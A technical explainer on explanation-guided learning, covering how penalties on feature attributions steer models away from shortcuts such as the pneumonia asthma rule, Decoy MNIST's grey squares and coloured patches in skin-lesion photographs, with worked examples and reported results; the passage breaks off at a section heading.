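# Guiding machine-learning models by penalising or rewarding their explanations

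## What it means to train a model on its explanations

Explanation-guided learning is a family of methods for training machine-learning models on both the correct answers and a person's judgements about which parts of the input should count towards those answers. A radiologist might outline the lesion in a scan, or a moderator might mark the words that make a comment abusive. The training procedure uses these marks to guide the model towards some features of the input and away from others. Researchers have tried this on photographs, medical images, text and tables. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists several other names for it, including explanation supervision and explanation alignment.

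Ordinary supervised training gives a model inputs and labels (the correct answers) and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss, a quantity that grows as the predictions get worse. The loss depends only on the model's answers, so two quite different rules that fit the labels equally well have the same loss. Incidental details of training then determine which rule the model learns.

### The asthma rule

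A standard example comes from a multi-institution project in the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can safely go home.

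The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers still chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and reached only 0.77. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 patients from the old study. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar suspicious patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed.

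Whether the rule is wrong depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, says that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who dies under the usual care, while a doctor deciding on admission wants to know who would die without it. Nothing in the records marks this difference, so a person who knows what the model is for has to make the correction.

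Ross's thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) retells this case in its introduction and asks how a network could still make use of such data despite the flaw. (One of its chapters gives the predicted outcome as readmission to hospital. In the original it was death.)

The asthma example is a harder case because the bad rule does improve predictions on the records. Often a good rule and a bad one fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from training. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found that models with matching held-out accuracy behaved quite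 differently on tests built to probe specific weaknesses. Ross's thesis gives a small example using toy images that can be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule on every restart.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses photographs of birds as its running example. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can separate them from landbirds by the background without learning anything about the birds. Models tend to rely on a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended features. "Disfavoured feature" is a wider term for anything a person says the model should not depend on. It fits asthma better than "shortcut"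 does, because asthma does affect the risk of dying, but in the opposite direction.

### Giving each feature a score

Comparing a person's marks with a model requires an explanation of the model's prediction in the same form. Feature attribution provides one by scoring each input feature (a pixel, a word, a table column) by its importance to one prediction. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heat map. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts feature attribution among the most common kinds of explanation.

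An input gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as each input feature changes slightly. Calculating it takes little extra computation because neural-network software already computes derivatives during training. But Ross acknowledges in his thesis that it can be too small to be informative for inputs far from the model's decision boundary.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. It weights each filter's map in a late layer by how strongly the output responds to it, then adds the maps together to give a coarse picture of which image regions mattered.

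Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a single input, collects the model's predictions on them, and fits a small linear model whose weights serve as the scores. These methods run the model many times per example, which is slow if every training step needs fresh explanations. Most guidance methods therefore use explanations that an optimiser can differentiate directly.

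### The objective

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write the classical form of the training objective as

$$\min_f \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}\big(\xi(f, X, Y), \tilde{E}\big)$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $Y$ their labels and $f$ the model, with predictions $f(X)$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The attribution method $\xi$ produces an explanation of $f$ on those examples. $\tilde{E}$ is the person's judgement, usually a mask that marks which features of each example are relevant or irrelevant. The explanation penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$ grows as the explanation departs from the mask. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the prediction loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

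For text, *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives the penalty as the distance between the person's score and the model's score for each word, summed over the words. Gao and colleagues add a third term for properties that an explanation should have regardless of what the person marked, such as highlighting only a few features.

Some invented numbers show what $\lambda$ does. Let the pneumonia model be a plain weighted sum with weight $w$ on asthma. The input gradient for asthma is then just $w$. Suppose the records favour $w = -0.8$, that moving away from this value raises the prediction loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(w + 0.8)^2$, and that the explanation penalty is $w^2$. Minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(w + 0.8)^2 + \lambda w^2$ gives

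$$w = \frac{-0.8}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ the weight shrinks to −0.4 and the prediction loss rises by 0.08, while with $\lambda = 4.5$ the weight shrinks to −0.08 and the loss rises by about 0.26. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore gradually weakens the asthma rule, but it also makes the model fit the records less well.

This penalty has two limits. First, it can push $w$ towards zero but cannot make it positive, because the mask doesn't specify a direction. Caruana and colleagues could redraw their readable model so that asthma raises the risk, but a mask cannot express that change. Second, the sum holds every other feature fixed. The pneumonia records have a separate column for wheezing, and a network that can no longer use asthma could learn part of the same rule from that column.

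Training can use a person's marks in three ways. The first is to penalise a disfavoured feature, as in the asthma calculation. The second is to reward an expected feature by pulling the attribution scores towards the region that an expert marked. This is harder to specify, because an irrelevant pixel should simply score zero, but it is much less clear how high a relevant one should score. The third leaves explanations out of the loss and uses the marked region to alter the training data. Dembinsky and colleagues test one objective that trains the model on the marked object with everything else removed, and another that discourages confident predictions when the object is removed. Both change the model's input, whereas an explanation penalty changes the model only through its explanation.

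Gao and colleagues point out that, when marking features, annotators miss important ones and include irrelevant ones far more often than they get a label wrong. Human marks are also usually yes-or-no, while attributions vary continuously, so the penalty needs some way to compare the two.

### Plausible and faithful

Guiding a model through its explanations assumes that changing the explanation changes the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides two terms for questioning this assumption. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person expects, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relies on. A model relies on a feature to the extent that its predictions change when someone removes or alters that feature.

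Explanations can have one property without the other. Take a bird classifier whose training photographs of waterbirds all carry a photographer's signature, a situation that Steinmann and colleagues imagine. Let $s$ run from 0 (no signature) to 1 (a clear one), let $b$ measure in the same way how much the bird itself looks like a waterbird, and suppose that training has produced the score

$$6 \cdot \min(2s, 1) + 0.5\,b - 3$$

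which the logistic function turns into a probability. A signed photograph of a duck has $s = b = 1$, so the score is 3.5 and the probability of "waterbird" is 97%. The signature's contribution has hit its ceiling. A slight change in $s$ changes nothing, and its input gradient is zero, while the gradient of the score for the bird is 0.5. A heat map of input gradients lights up the duck and nothing else, which is just what a birdwatcher would hope for.

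Deleting the duck's features leaves the probability at 95%, while deleting the signature lowers it to 8%, so the explanation is plausible but badly unfaithful. Worse, if annotators mark every clear signature they see as irrelevant, a penalty on the input gradient is already zero on every marked photograph and does nothing to reduce the model's reliance on the signature.

These numbers are made up, but published work raises the same concern. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that attribution methods are too unreliable to be a good signal to optimise, and proposes making the explanations more robust during training.

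Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not measure its faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They describe erasure tests instead, which remove the highest-scoring features and check that the prediction changes, or remove the lowest-scoring ones and check that it stays the same. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

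### Why accuracy can fall when guidance works

Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of bird photographs, and a model can reach at most 90% accuracy from the bird alone. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on new photographs of the same kind, but 50% on photographs that pair birds and backgrounds at random, with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. A guided model that uses only the bird scores 90% on both sets, so on the usual test it does five points worse than the model that uses the background.

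In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data that keep the training correlations, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on test data where those correlations are changed. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, the shortcut still helps on the in-distribution test, so a model that stops using it may score lower there while becoming more robust. But a penalty that merely damages the model would also lower in-distribution accuracy, so a drop alone doesn't show that the guidance worked. Shifted accuracy distinguishes the two cases. Reporting only shifted accuracy, however, would hide any accuracy lost through the guidance where the training correlations still hold.

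When the data are underspecified, some equally accurate model without the shortcut exists, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that training can be steered towards it without reducing in-distribution accuracy. In other cases, avoiding the shortcut does reduce accuracy. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous. Their judgement may use information missing from the photograph, in which case the most accurate model on those photographs has to use the ink.

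The asthma example is similar to the ink example, but it has a further difficulty. A proper shifted test would need data on pneumonia patients with asthma who did not get intensive care, and withholding care to collect that data would be unethical. A hospital that repaired the model could use its records to measure how much accuracy the model lost, but it would have to argue for the benefit on medical grounds.

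### From highlighted reviews to neural networks

The practice is older than deep learning. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight phrases in film reviews that gave a reason to see the film or avoid it. They called these phrases rationales, and the term is still used for the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for its label. The classifier was a support vector machine, which here assigns a weight to every word and separates positive from negative reviews by as wide a margin as it can.

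For each review $x$ they made contrast copies $v$, each with one rationale deleted. A positive review without its praise should look less positive, so they added the constraint

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

where $w$ is the vector of word weights and $\mu$ is the required gap in confidence. For negative reviews the sign flips. The constraint is soft, so the classifier can violate it at a price, and that price plays much the same role as $\lambda$. No attribution method is involved. In today's terms this is the mask used to alter the training data.

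With the full training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking rationales as well as labels took three of the four annotators about twice as long as labelling alone, and the fourth about four and a half times as long. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain shows that rationales help a model learn more from the same number of reviews, but it is little evidence about shortcuts. Hartmann and Sonntag write that this kind of efficiency motivated the early work, and that better performance on unfamiliar data and less bias are among the other aims of studies.

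By 2016, Zhang and colleagues had trained neural networks on rationales, using an architecture built for text classification. In 2017, Ross and colleagues penalised input gradients on features a person had marked as irrelevant, a method that works for any model whose output can be differentiated. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) credits Ross and colleagues as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to include a model's explanation in the training loss. Later researchers changed the attribution method or the form of the penalty, and some had a person correct explanations during training.

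### What to ask of a guided model

Judging whether training a model on its explanations worked in a particular case requires checking both which features the model relies on and how accurate it is. Removing or altering features tests whether the model now relies less on the disfavoured feature, or more on the expected one. A better-looking heat map is not enough to show this. Accuracy needs to be compared before and after the training, on both in-distribution and shifted data.

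The third question, fairness, is whether the model's errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. An average can hide this, so the test has to compare results group by group.

The last question is whether people trust the model more, and whether they have reason to. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would do better with that system than without it because a sensible-looking explanation would indicate a correct answer, but they would still know nothing about how the system had reached it.

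## Digits with a misleading grey square

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested the input-gradient penalty on handwritten digits with an added shortcut. They built a dataset called Decoy MNIST by putting a 4-by-4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. In the training images, the square's brightness is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (255), a 3 has a light grey one (180) and a 7 has a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the brightness is random.

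A network can predict the training labels from either the digit or the grey square, but the square is useless on the test images. On plain MNIST, the network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. On Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. In one example, it misclassified a 7 as a 3 because of the square in the corner.

### The penalty, term by term

The training loss has three parts:

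$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the features (pixels, for an image) and $k$ over the classes. The first part is the ordinary prediction loss. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability for class $k$, so this part is small when the predicted probability of the correct class is high.

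The second part is the explanation penalty. The mask $A$ has one entry for every feature of every example, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if a person says that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The penalty squares the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities for each marked feature and adds up the squares, and $\lambda_1$ is its weight.

The third part is weight decay, a common addition that keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small and does not involve the mask.

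Ross and colleagues used a mask to shrink the gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarge those on relevant ones. It is hard to say how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, and a good model should often have small gradients even on the features it uses, because a clear 7 is still a clear 7 after a slight change.

They also had reasons for penalising marked features softly, example by example. A single list of irrelevant features for the whole dataset would not work when the same pixel matters in one image but not in another. Deleting the marked features would treat the mask as exact, but people make mistakes when marking them. Altering the marked features at random during training would require someone to decide what a sensible alteration is for each kind of data.

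An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so a user can mark only a few examples. A mask of all ones shrinks every input gradient. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun showed in 1992 that shrinking these gradients can improve a network's performance on new data, even when nobody has marked any examples.

### A model with two features

A logistic model with two features shows what the penalty does. The features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each either 1 or −1, and the model gives the positive class a probability of $p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the training data the two features always agree, and the label is positive when both are 1. A person wants the model to use $x_1$ and marks $x_2$ as disfavoured.

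The weights (2, 3) and (5, 0) both give a score of 5 and $p = 0.993$ at $x = (1, 1)$, and both give $p = 0.007$ at $x = (-1, -1)$. Their prediction losses are the same on every training example, so ordinary training does not favour (5, 0).

With two classes, the summed log-probability is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, and its gradient for the second feature works out as

$$(1-p)\,w_2 - p\,w_2 = (1-2p)\,w_2$$

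At $x = (1, 1)$ the weights (2, 3) make this −2.96, and the penalty is its square, about 8.76. The weights (5, 0) make it exactly 0. After deployment the features might disagree, as in $x = (1, -1)$, with the label still following $x_1$. The model with weights (2, 3) then gives a probability of 0.27 and gets the answer wrong, while the model with weights (5, 0) still gives 0.993.

Weight decay, by contrast, favours the model that fails, (2, 3), because its squared weights add up to 13, compared with 25 for (5, 0). With the $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$ that Ross and colleagues used, this advantage is only 0.0012, and any $\lambda_1$ above about 0.00014 outweighs it even with a single training example.

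Using log-probabilities matters too. The gradient of the plain probability is $p(1-p)\,w_2$, which is only about 0.02 for the weights (2, 3) at $x = (1, 1)$. Its square is some 20,000 times smaller than 8.76, so a confident model would incur almost no penalty for using the disfavoured feature. Taking the logarithm for the predicted class alone doesn't help, since $(1-p)\,w_2$ is also about 0.02. The value of 8.76 comes from the rejected class, whose log-probability changes steeply.

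Ross and colleagues justify penalising log-probabilities empirically, saying it "performed best in practice". They found summing over the classes slightly more stable than using the predicted class, but they call the two comparable, which is surprising given the arithmetic at $x = (1, 1)$. Perhaps the early stages of training matter most, when probabilities are still near one half and the predicted class also has a sizeable gradient. The sum is also zero at $p = 0.5$ whatever $w_2$ is, so in a two-class model it has no effect on examples that lie exactly on the decision boundary.

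### Setting the penalty weight

Researchers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, because a model that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about the same size. This gave the highest test accuracy in their trials, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a far larger $\lambda_1$, the prediction loss had little effect on training and the model did no better than guessing. In most of their experiments, this rule gave $\lambda_1 = 1000$.

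### What happened on the digits and two other datasets

With the grey squares marked in every training image, the network's accuracy on the Decoy MNIST test rose from 55% to about 96%, the same level it reached on plain MNIST. The guided and unguided networks had the same architecture and weight decay. The gain is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network relied on, because the test squares carry no information about the digit, and a network that still gave them much weight could not have scored so high.

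Iris-Cancer is a table built for the same purpose. Ross and colleagues took 50 tumours from each of the two classes in a breast-cancer dataset and attached to each row four measurements of an iris flower, with a different species for each tumour class. The table has 100 rows and 34 columns. Over 350 random splits into training and test rows, an unguided network averaged 92% accuracy on the test rows. To test its reliance on the flower columns, the researchers removed them from the test rows, and its average fell to 81%. A network penalised for its gradients on those columns scored almost the same with and without them.

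The perturbation method LIME picked out only one important feature on this table, which came from the cancer data. The 11-point drop shows that the flower columns mattered, so the input gradients, which highlighted them, were the more faithful explanation. They were also much faster to compute. On Decoy MNIST, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation on a laptop, while input gradients took 0.000045 seconds. The paper gives these times only as a rough guide, but at that rate LIME would need about a day to explain MNIST's 60,000 training images once.

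Ross and colleagues tested how many examples someone has to mark, using the 5×5-pixel toy images on which their unguided network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network switch to the top row, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. When they put marked images into every training batch, 50 were enough, or 0.2%. If those 50 had instead been spread randomly across batches of 256, a typical batch would have contained one marked image or none, and many training steps would have involved no penalty.

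Over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of masks, the network mixed the two rules, so a penalty that is slightly too weak may leave part of the shortcut in place.

### Why a mask can save data

The toy images also showed that masks can replace labelled examples. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was fairly large. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since four corners can share a colour in 4 ways while three pixels can all differ in 24 ways.

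Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, offer a theory of such savings. Training picks one model from a set of candidates $\mathcal{H}$, for example all the networks of a given size. A constraint on explanations removes the candidates that violate it by more than some tolerance $\tau$ on average, and leaves a smaller set $\mathcal{H}_\tau$. If there are enough marked examples to measure the violation accurately, their main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the model with the fewest training mistakes in this smaller set is at most

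$$\text{err}(h^*_\tau) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_\tau) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. The first term is the error of the best model left in the set. $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the candidates could fit purely random labels on $n$ examples. A set that can fit anything offers little assurance that a good fit means something, and shrinking the set lowers this term. But if $\tau$ is too small, the constraint may throw out every good model, and then the first term rises.

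For a linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights. If a constraint requires this list to point within an angle $\tau$ of a known direction, and the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the constraint multiplies the bound on $R_n$ by roughly $\sin\tau$. With 784 features, as in an MNIST image, and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the bound falls to about a tenth of its unconstrained value. Since the bound also falls with the square root of $n$, the number of labelled examples, the constrained model would need only about a hundredth as many examples to reach the same bound.

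For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, they require the gradient to stay within a distance $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. Their bound beats the standard one when

$$\tau < \frac{2B}{3m}$$

where $B$ caps the total size of the output weights. This means that each unit's weight can move by at most two-thirds of the average weight that the cap allows. Both constraints give the model much more information than a mask does, because they describe the whole gradient, while a mask only asks for zeros in some places.

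The benefit fades as labelled data accumulate, since $R_n$ goes to zero with or without the constraint. The theorem only limits how large the error can be, so it does not guarantee that a smaller set will do better, and the toy network with marked corners did worse at first. The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. It therefore helps to explain the savings on the toy images, but it does not apply to the recovery on Decoy MNIST, where the test squares follow a different rule.

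Pukdee and colleagues discuss the MNIST penalty as a case where no formula gives the right mask for a new image. A model that ignores the background on marked images will also tend to ignore it on new ones if the rule behind the masks is simple enough to learn from the marked examples. Their alternative to a direct penalty trains a teacher model to satisfy the constraint, then trains a student on the labels and the teacher's predictions for unlabelled data. In their experiments with small networks, this method matched the desired gradients on new inputs better than a direct penalty did, though the penalty they tested, which was much like Ross's, was used without weight decay. Their method also needs fewer gradient-penalty updates, which took 2.5 times as long to compute as updates for the prediction loss.

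### Finding another explanation without a mask

When nobody knows which features are wrong, Ross and colleagues propose "find-another-explanation", which trains a series of models. The first model trains without a mask. For each training example, the procedure then masks the features whose input gradients are at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one. The second model trains with a penalty on the masked features, so it has to fit the labels some other way. The procedure adds the features with the second model's largest gradients to the mask for the third model, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. A domain expert then chooses the model whose explanations are most sensible.

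On the toy images, the second model found the top-row rule, and the third, which could use neither rule, did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy on plain MNIST, although nobody had marked the squares. On Iris-Cancer, the later models did worse in training but better on the test rows without flower measurements. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the important words changed from model to model and remained mostly intuitive, but test accuracy was unstable.

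The expert's choice matters a lot. On Decoy MNIST, some of the last models in the series went back to using the squares, and testing on held-out images with the same correlations as the training data would not reveal this.

Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, adds a case in which the procedure fails. One class lies in the upper right quarter of a plane and the other in the lower left. A vertical or a horizontal boundary would separate them perfectly, but the first network learned a diagonal boundary that uses both features. Both features then go into the mask, so every later model is penalised for using either one. The two-feature logistic model would have the same problem, because weight decay favours equal weights. The thesis suggests training the models together, with a penalty on pairs of models whose gradients point in similar directions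 (the squared cosine of the angle between them). In the example, this produced the vertical and the horizontal boundary.

### An easy test, and some harder ones

Decoy MNIST is an unusually favourable case for a mask. The researchers had added the shortcut themselves, so they could mark it exactly with no human effort. The grey square covers 16 of 784 pixels and sits in a corner, where MNIST digits have no strokes, so a penalty there removes no useful information. Painting all four corners black before training would also have solved the problem. Masks for real data are rarely this precise. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the masks for their own, more robust version of the penalty, enlarging them did the most damage, because an enlarged mask also covers useful parts of the image.

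They also repeated the original test in 2025 with a different small network. Without guidance, its accuracy averaged 63.9% over the ten digits and was 22.4% on the worst one. With Ross's penalty, these rose to 92.2% and 85.4%. The method still works, though one digit is weaker than the average suggests.

Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had masks, and on Decoy MNIST the accuracy of models trained with Ross's penalty hardly changed. But accuracy fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value. They suspect that in much of the earlier work, weight decay either did the most to control reliance on shortcuts or was at least indispensable. Weight decay cannot explain the 2017 recovery by itself, because Ross and colleagues used the same amount with and without the mask, but it may well have been necessary.

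Surprisingly, weight decay helps even though it favours the wrong model in the two-feature example. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give a reason that applies to models with curved boundaries. The explanation penalty flattens the model's response to a disfavoured feature only at the training examples. In Decoy MNIST, every training 7 has a square of brightness 80, but a test 7 may have a square of brightness 180. As with the photographer's signature, the model's answer can still change between 80 and 180 even if the gradient is zero at 80.

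Heo and colleagues show this on a plane with a small network that should ignore each point's vertical position. With the penalty but no weight decay, the boundary ran vertically past every training point and curved elsewhere. With strong weight decay, it straightened out. They also prove a version of the claim for Gaussian processes, a class of models with an explicit setting for smoothness. Even with the gradient fixed at zero at every training point, the output can shift when the disfavoured feature changes, and the lower limit they derive for this shift becomes small only if the whole function is very smooth. However, smoothness also makes the model less responsive to the features it should use.

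That drawback appeared in their harder version of Decoy MNIST. The decoy fills half of the image and swaps sides with the digit at random. Its colour indicates the correct label in the training images but always a wrong one in the test images. An unguided network averaged 15.1% accuracy, close to guessing, and 10.5% on its worst digit. Ross's penalty raised these figures to 72.5% and 46.2%, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

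The gradients suggest that this happened because the penalty had also damped the network's response to the digit. Gradients on the decoy half had become tiny, as intended, but they were still typically about 26% as large as those on the digit half. Combining the penalty with robust training, which changes the marked pixels during training and requires the answer to stay the same, brought the averages to about 97% and the worst digit to about 95%. Ghitu and colleagues later built this kind of robustness into the penalty, and their version also did better on photographs of skin lesions, where the original penalty had lowered average accuracy.

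## Skin-cancer images with coloured patches

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions for training and testing diagnostic software. In one widely used set, about half of the benign lesions have a brightly coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, next to them, and none of the malignant ones do. A network can easily learn the shortcut that a patch means "benign". The patches were already in the data, unlike the grey squares in Decoy MNIST.

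Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained a network to ignore the patches. They used 21,654 photographs with a definite diagnosis, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. A model that always answers "benign" would be right on 89% of these, so they gave the two classes equal weight in the loss and chose metrics on which such a model would not score well.

A program found the patches, so making the masks took almost no manual work. It first used SLIC, a standard segmentation algorithm, to divide each photograph into regions of similar colour, and a patch usually formed its own region. It then calculated each region's average colour and marked the regions that differed strongly from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Patches stood out in different ways (some were much more saturated than the skin, for example), so the program filtered the regions repeatedly on different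 colour measures. The rule could mistake darker skin for a patch, so it would need changing before use on a more varied group of patients.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues replaced the input gradient with contextual decomposition, an attribution method that scores a whole group of features at once. Take the pixels of a patch as the group. The method splits the network's final score $g(x)$ for each class into two parts:

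$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the part due to the patch, and $\gamma$ is everything else, including effects that depend on both the patch and the rest of the image.

The split starts at the input, where $\beta$ contains the patch pixels and $\gamma$ contains the others, and passes through the network one layer at a time. Many layers add a constant to a weighted sum of their inputs. The weights can act on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, but some rule has to divide the constant between them. Another common layer, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It also needs a rule, because applying it to each part separately doesn't generally give results that add up to the layer's real output. One option is to apply the ReLU to $\beta$ alone and subtract the result from the layer's real output to get the new $\gamma$.

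The bird example with the photographer's signature shows why this can be better than a gradient. The model's score was $6\min(2s,1) + 0.5b - 3$, where $s$ is the signature and $b$ the bird. A small network can compute it with three hidden units, $\text{ReLU}(2s)$, $\text{ReLU}(2s-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b)$, which the output layer multiplies by 6, −6 and 0.5 before subtracting 3. Let $s = b = 1$, choose the signature as the group, and divide each constant in proportion to the sizes of the two parts.

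- In the first unit, the signature's part is 2.
- In the second unit, only the signature contributes, so it takes the whole constant of −1, and its part is 1.
- At the output, the signature's part is 12 − 6 = 6 and the bird's is 0.5. Dividing the final −3 in the same proportion leaves $\beta = 3.23$ and $\gamma = 0.27$.

The two parts add up to the score of 3.5, and the signature accounts for 92% of it, although its input gradient is zero. This share depends on the rules, because if the −1 in the second unit went to the remainder instead, the signature's part would be exactly zero.

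Rieger and colleagues call their method contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). The loss is

$$\sum_i \sum_c -y_{ic}\log f(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

The first part is the ordinary prediction loss over examples $i$ and classes $c$. In the second, $S$ runs over the marked groups of features, and $e_{i,S}$ is the importance a person thinks the group should have, which is zero for a patch. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences.

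Training works by calculating how the loss changes with each weight. With the gradient penalty, the loss contains the rate at which the output changes with the input, so the software has to differentiate twice. Rieger and colleagues say that this more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP needs only one round of differentiation, because the network calculates $\beta$ on its way from input to output, as it does a prediction.

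Still, CDEP doesn't always take less time or memory than the gradient penalty. In a timing test on Decoy MNIST, one pass through the training data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither, and CDEP also used the most memory. CDEP saves computation when most of a large network stays fixed. For the skin images, Rieger and colleagues took VGG16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained only its last few layers. CDEP then needs no derivatives for the fixed layers, while an input gradient requires derivatives through every layer back to the pixels.

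### Results on the skin images

The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancers that the network finds with the share of its cancer diagnoses that are correct. These are the 2020 averages over three training runs:

| Training | F1, test images without patches | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 |
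| Unguided, patched images left out of training | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On the images without patches, an F1 of 0.56 means about 157 mistakes (missed cancers and false alarms together) for every 100 cancers found. CDEP reduces this to about 128. Leaving the patched images out of training, with no explanation penalty, also reduces it, to about 139.

CDEP's advantage over that simple baseline is only 0.02. The standard deviations were below 0.012, but with three runs each, the gap is weak evidence that penalising explanations adds anything. On AUC the gap was 0.01 (0.89 against 0.88). The baseline also had about 45% fewer photographs to train on, because it leaves out half of the benign images. It needs some images without the shortcut, so it wouldn't work on Decoy MNIST, where every training image has a square. For the ISIC patches, however, it is the obvious first method to try, and it can use the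 same patch-finding program.

The gradient penalty's poor result is hard to interpret. Its memory use limited Rieger and colleagues to 16 images per training step, and the loss overflowed at all but very low learning rates, so they could not search widely for good settings. They suggest that penalising gradients interferes with learning the relevant features, but poor tuning could also explain the result.

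Heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a different attribution method from the one in the penalty, showed less importance on the patches after CDEP. They also showed that both the guided and the unguided network had learned to use rulers as a shortcut. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they think is cancerous, and in a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones included some kind of measure. The penalty did not discourage this shortcut because nobody had marked the rulers in the images. Ghitu and colleagues note that a model may even rely more heavily on one shortcut when it can no longer use another.

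### Coloured digits and planted words

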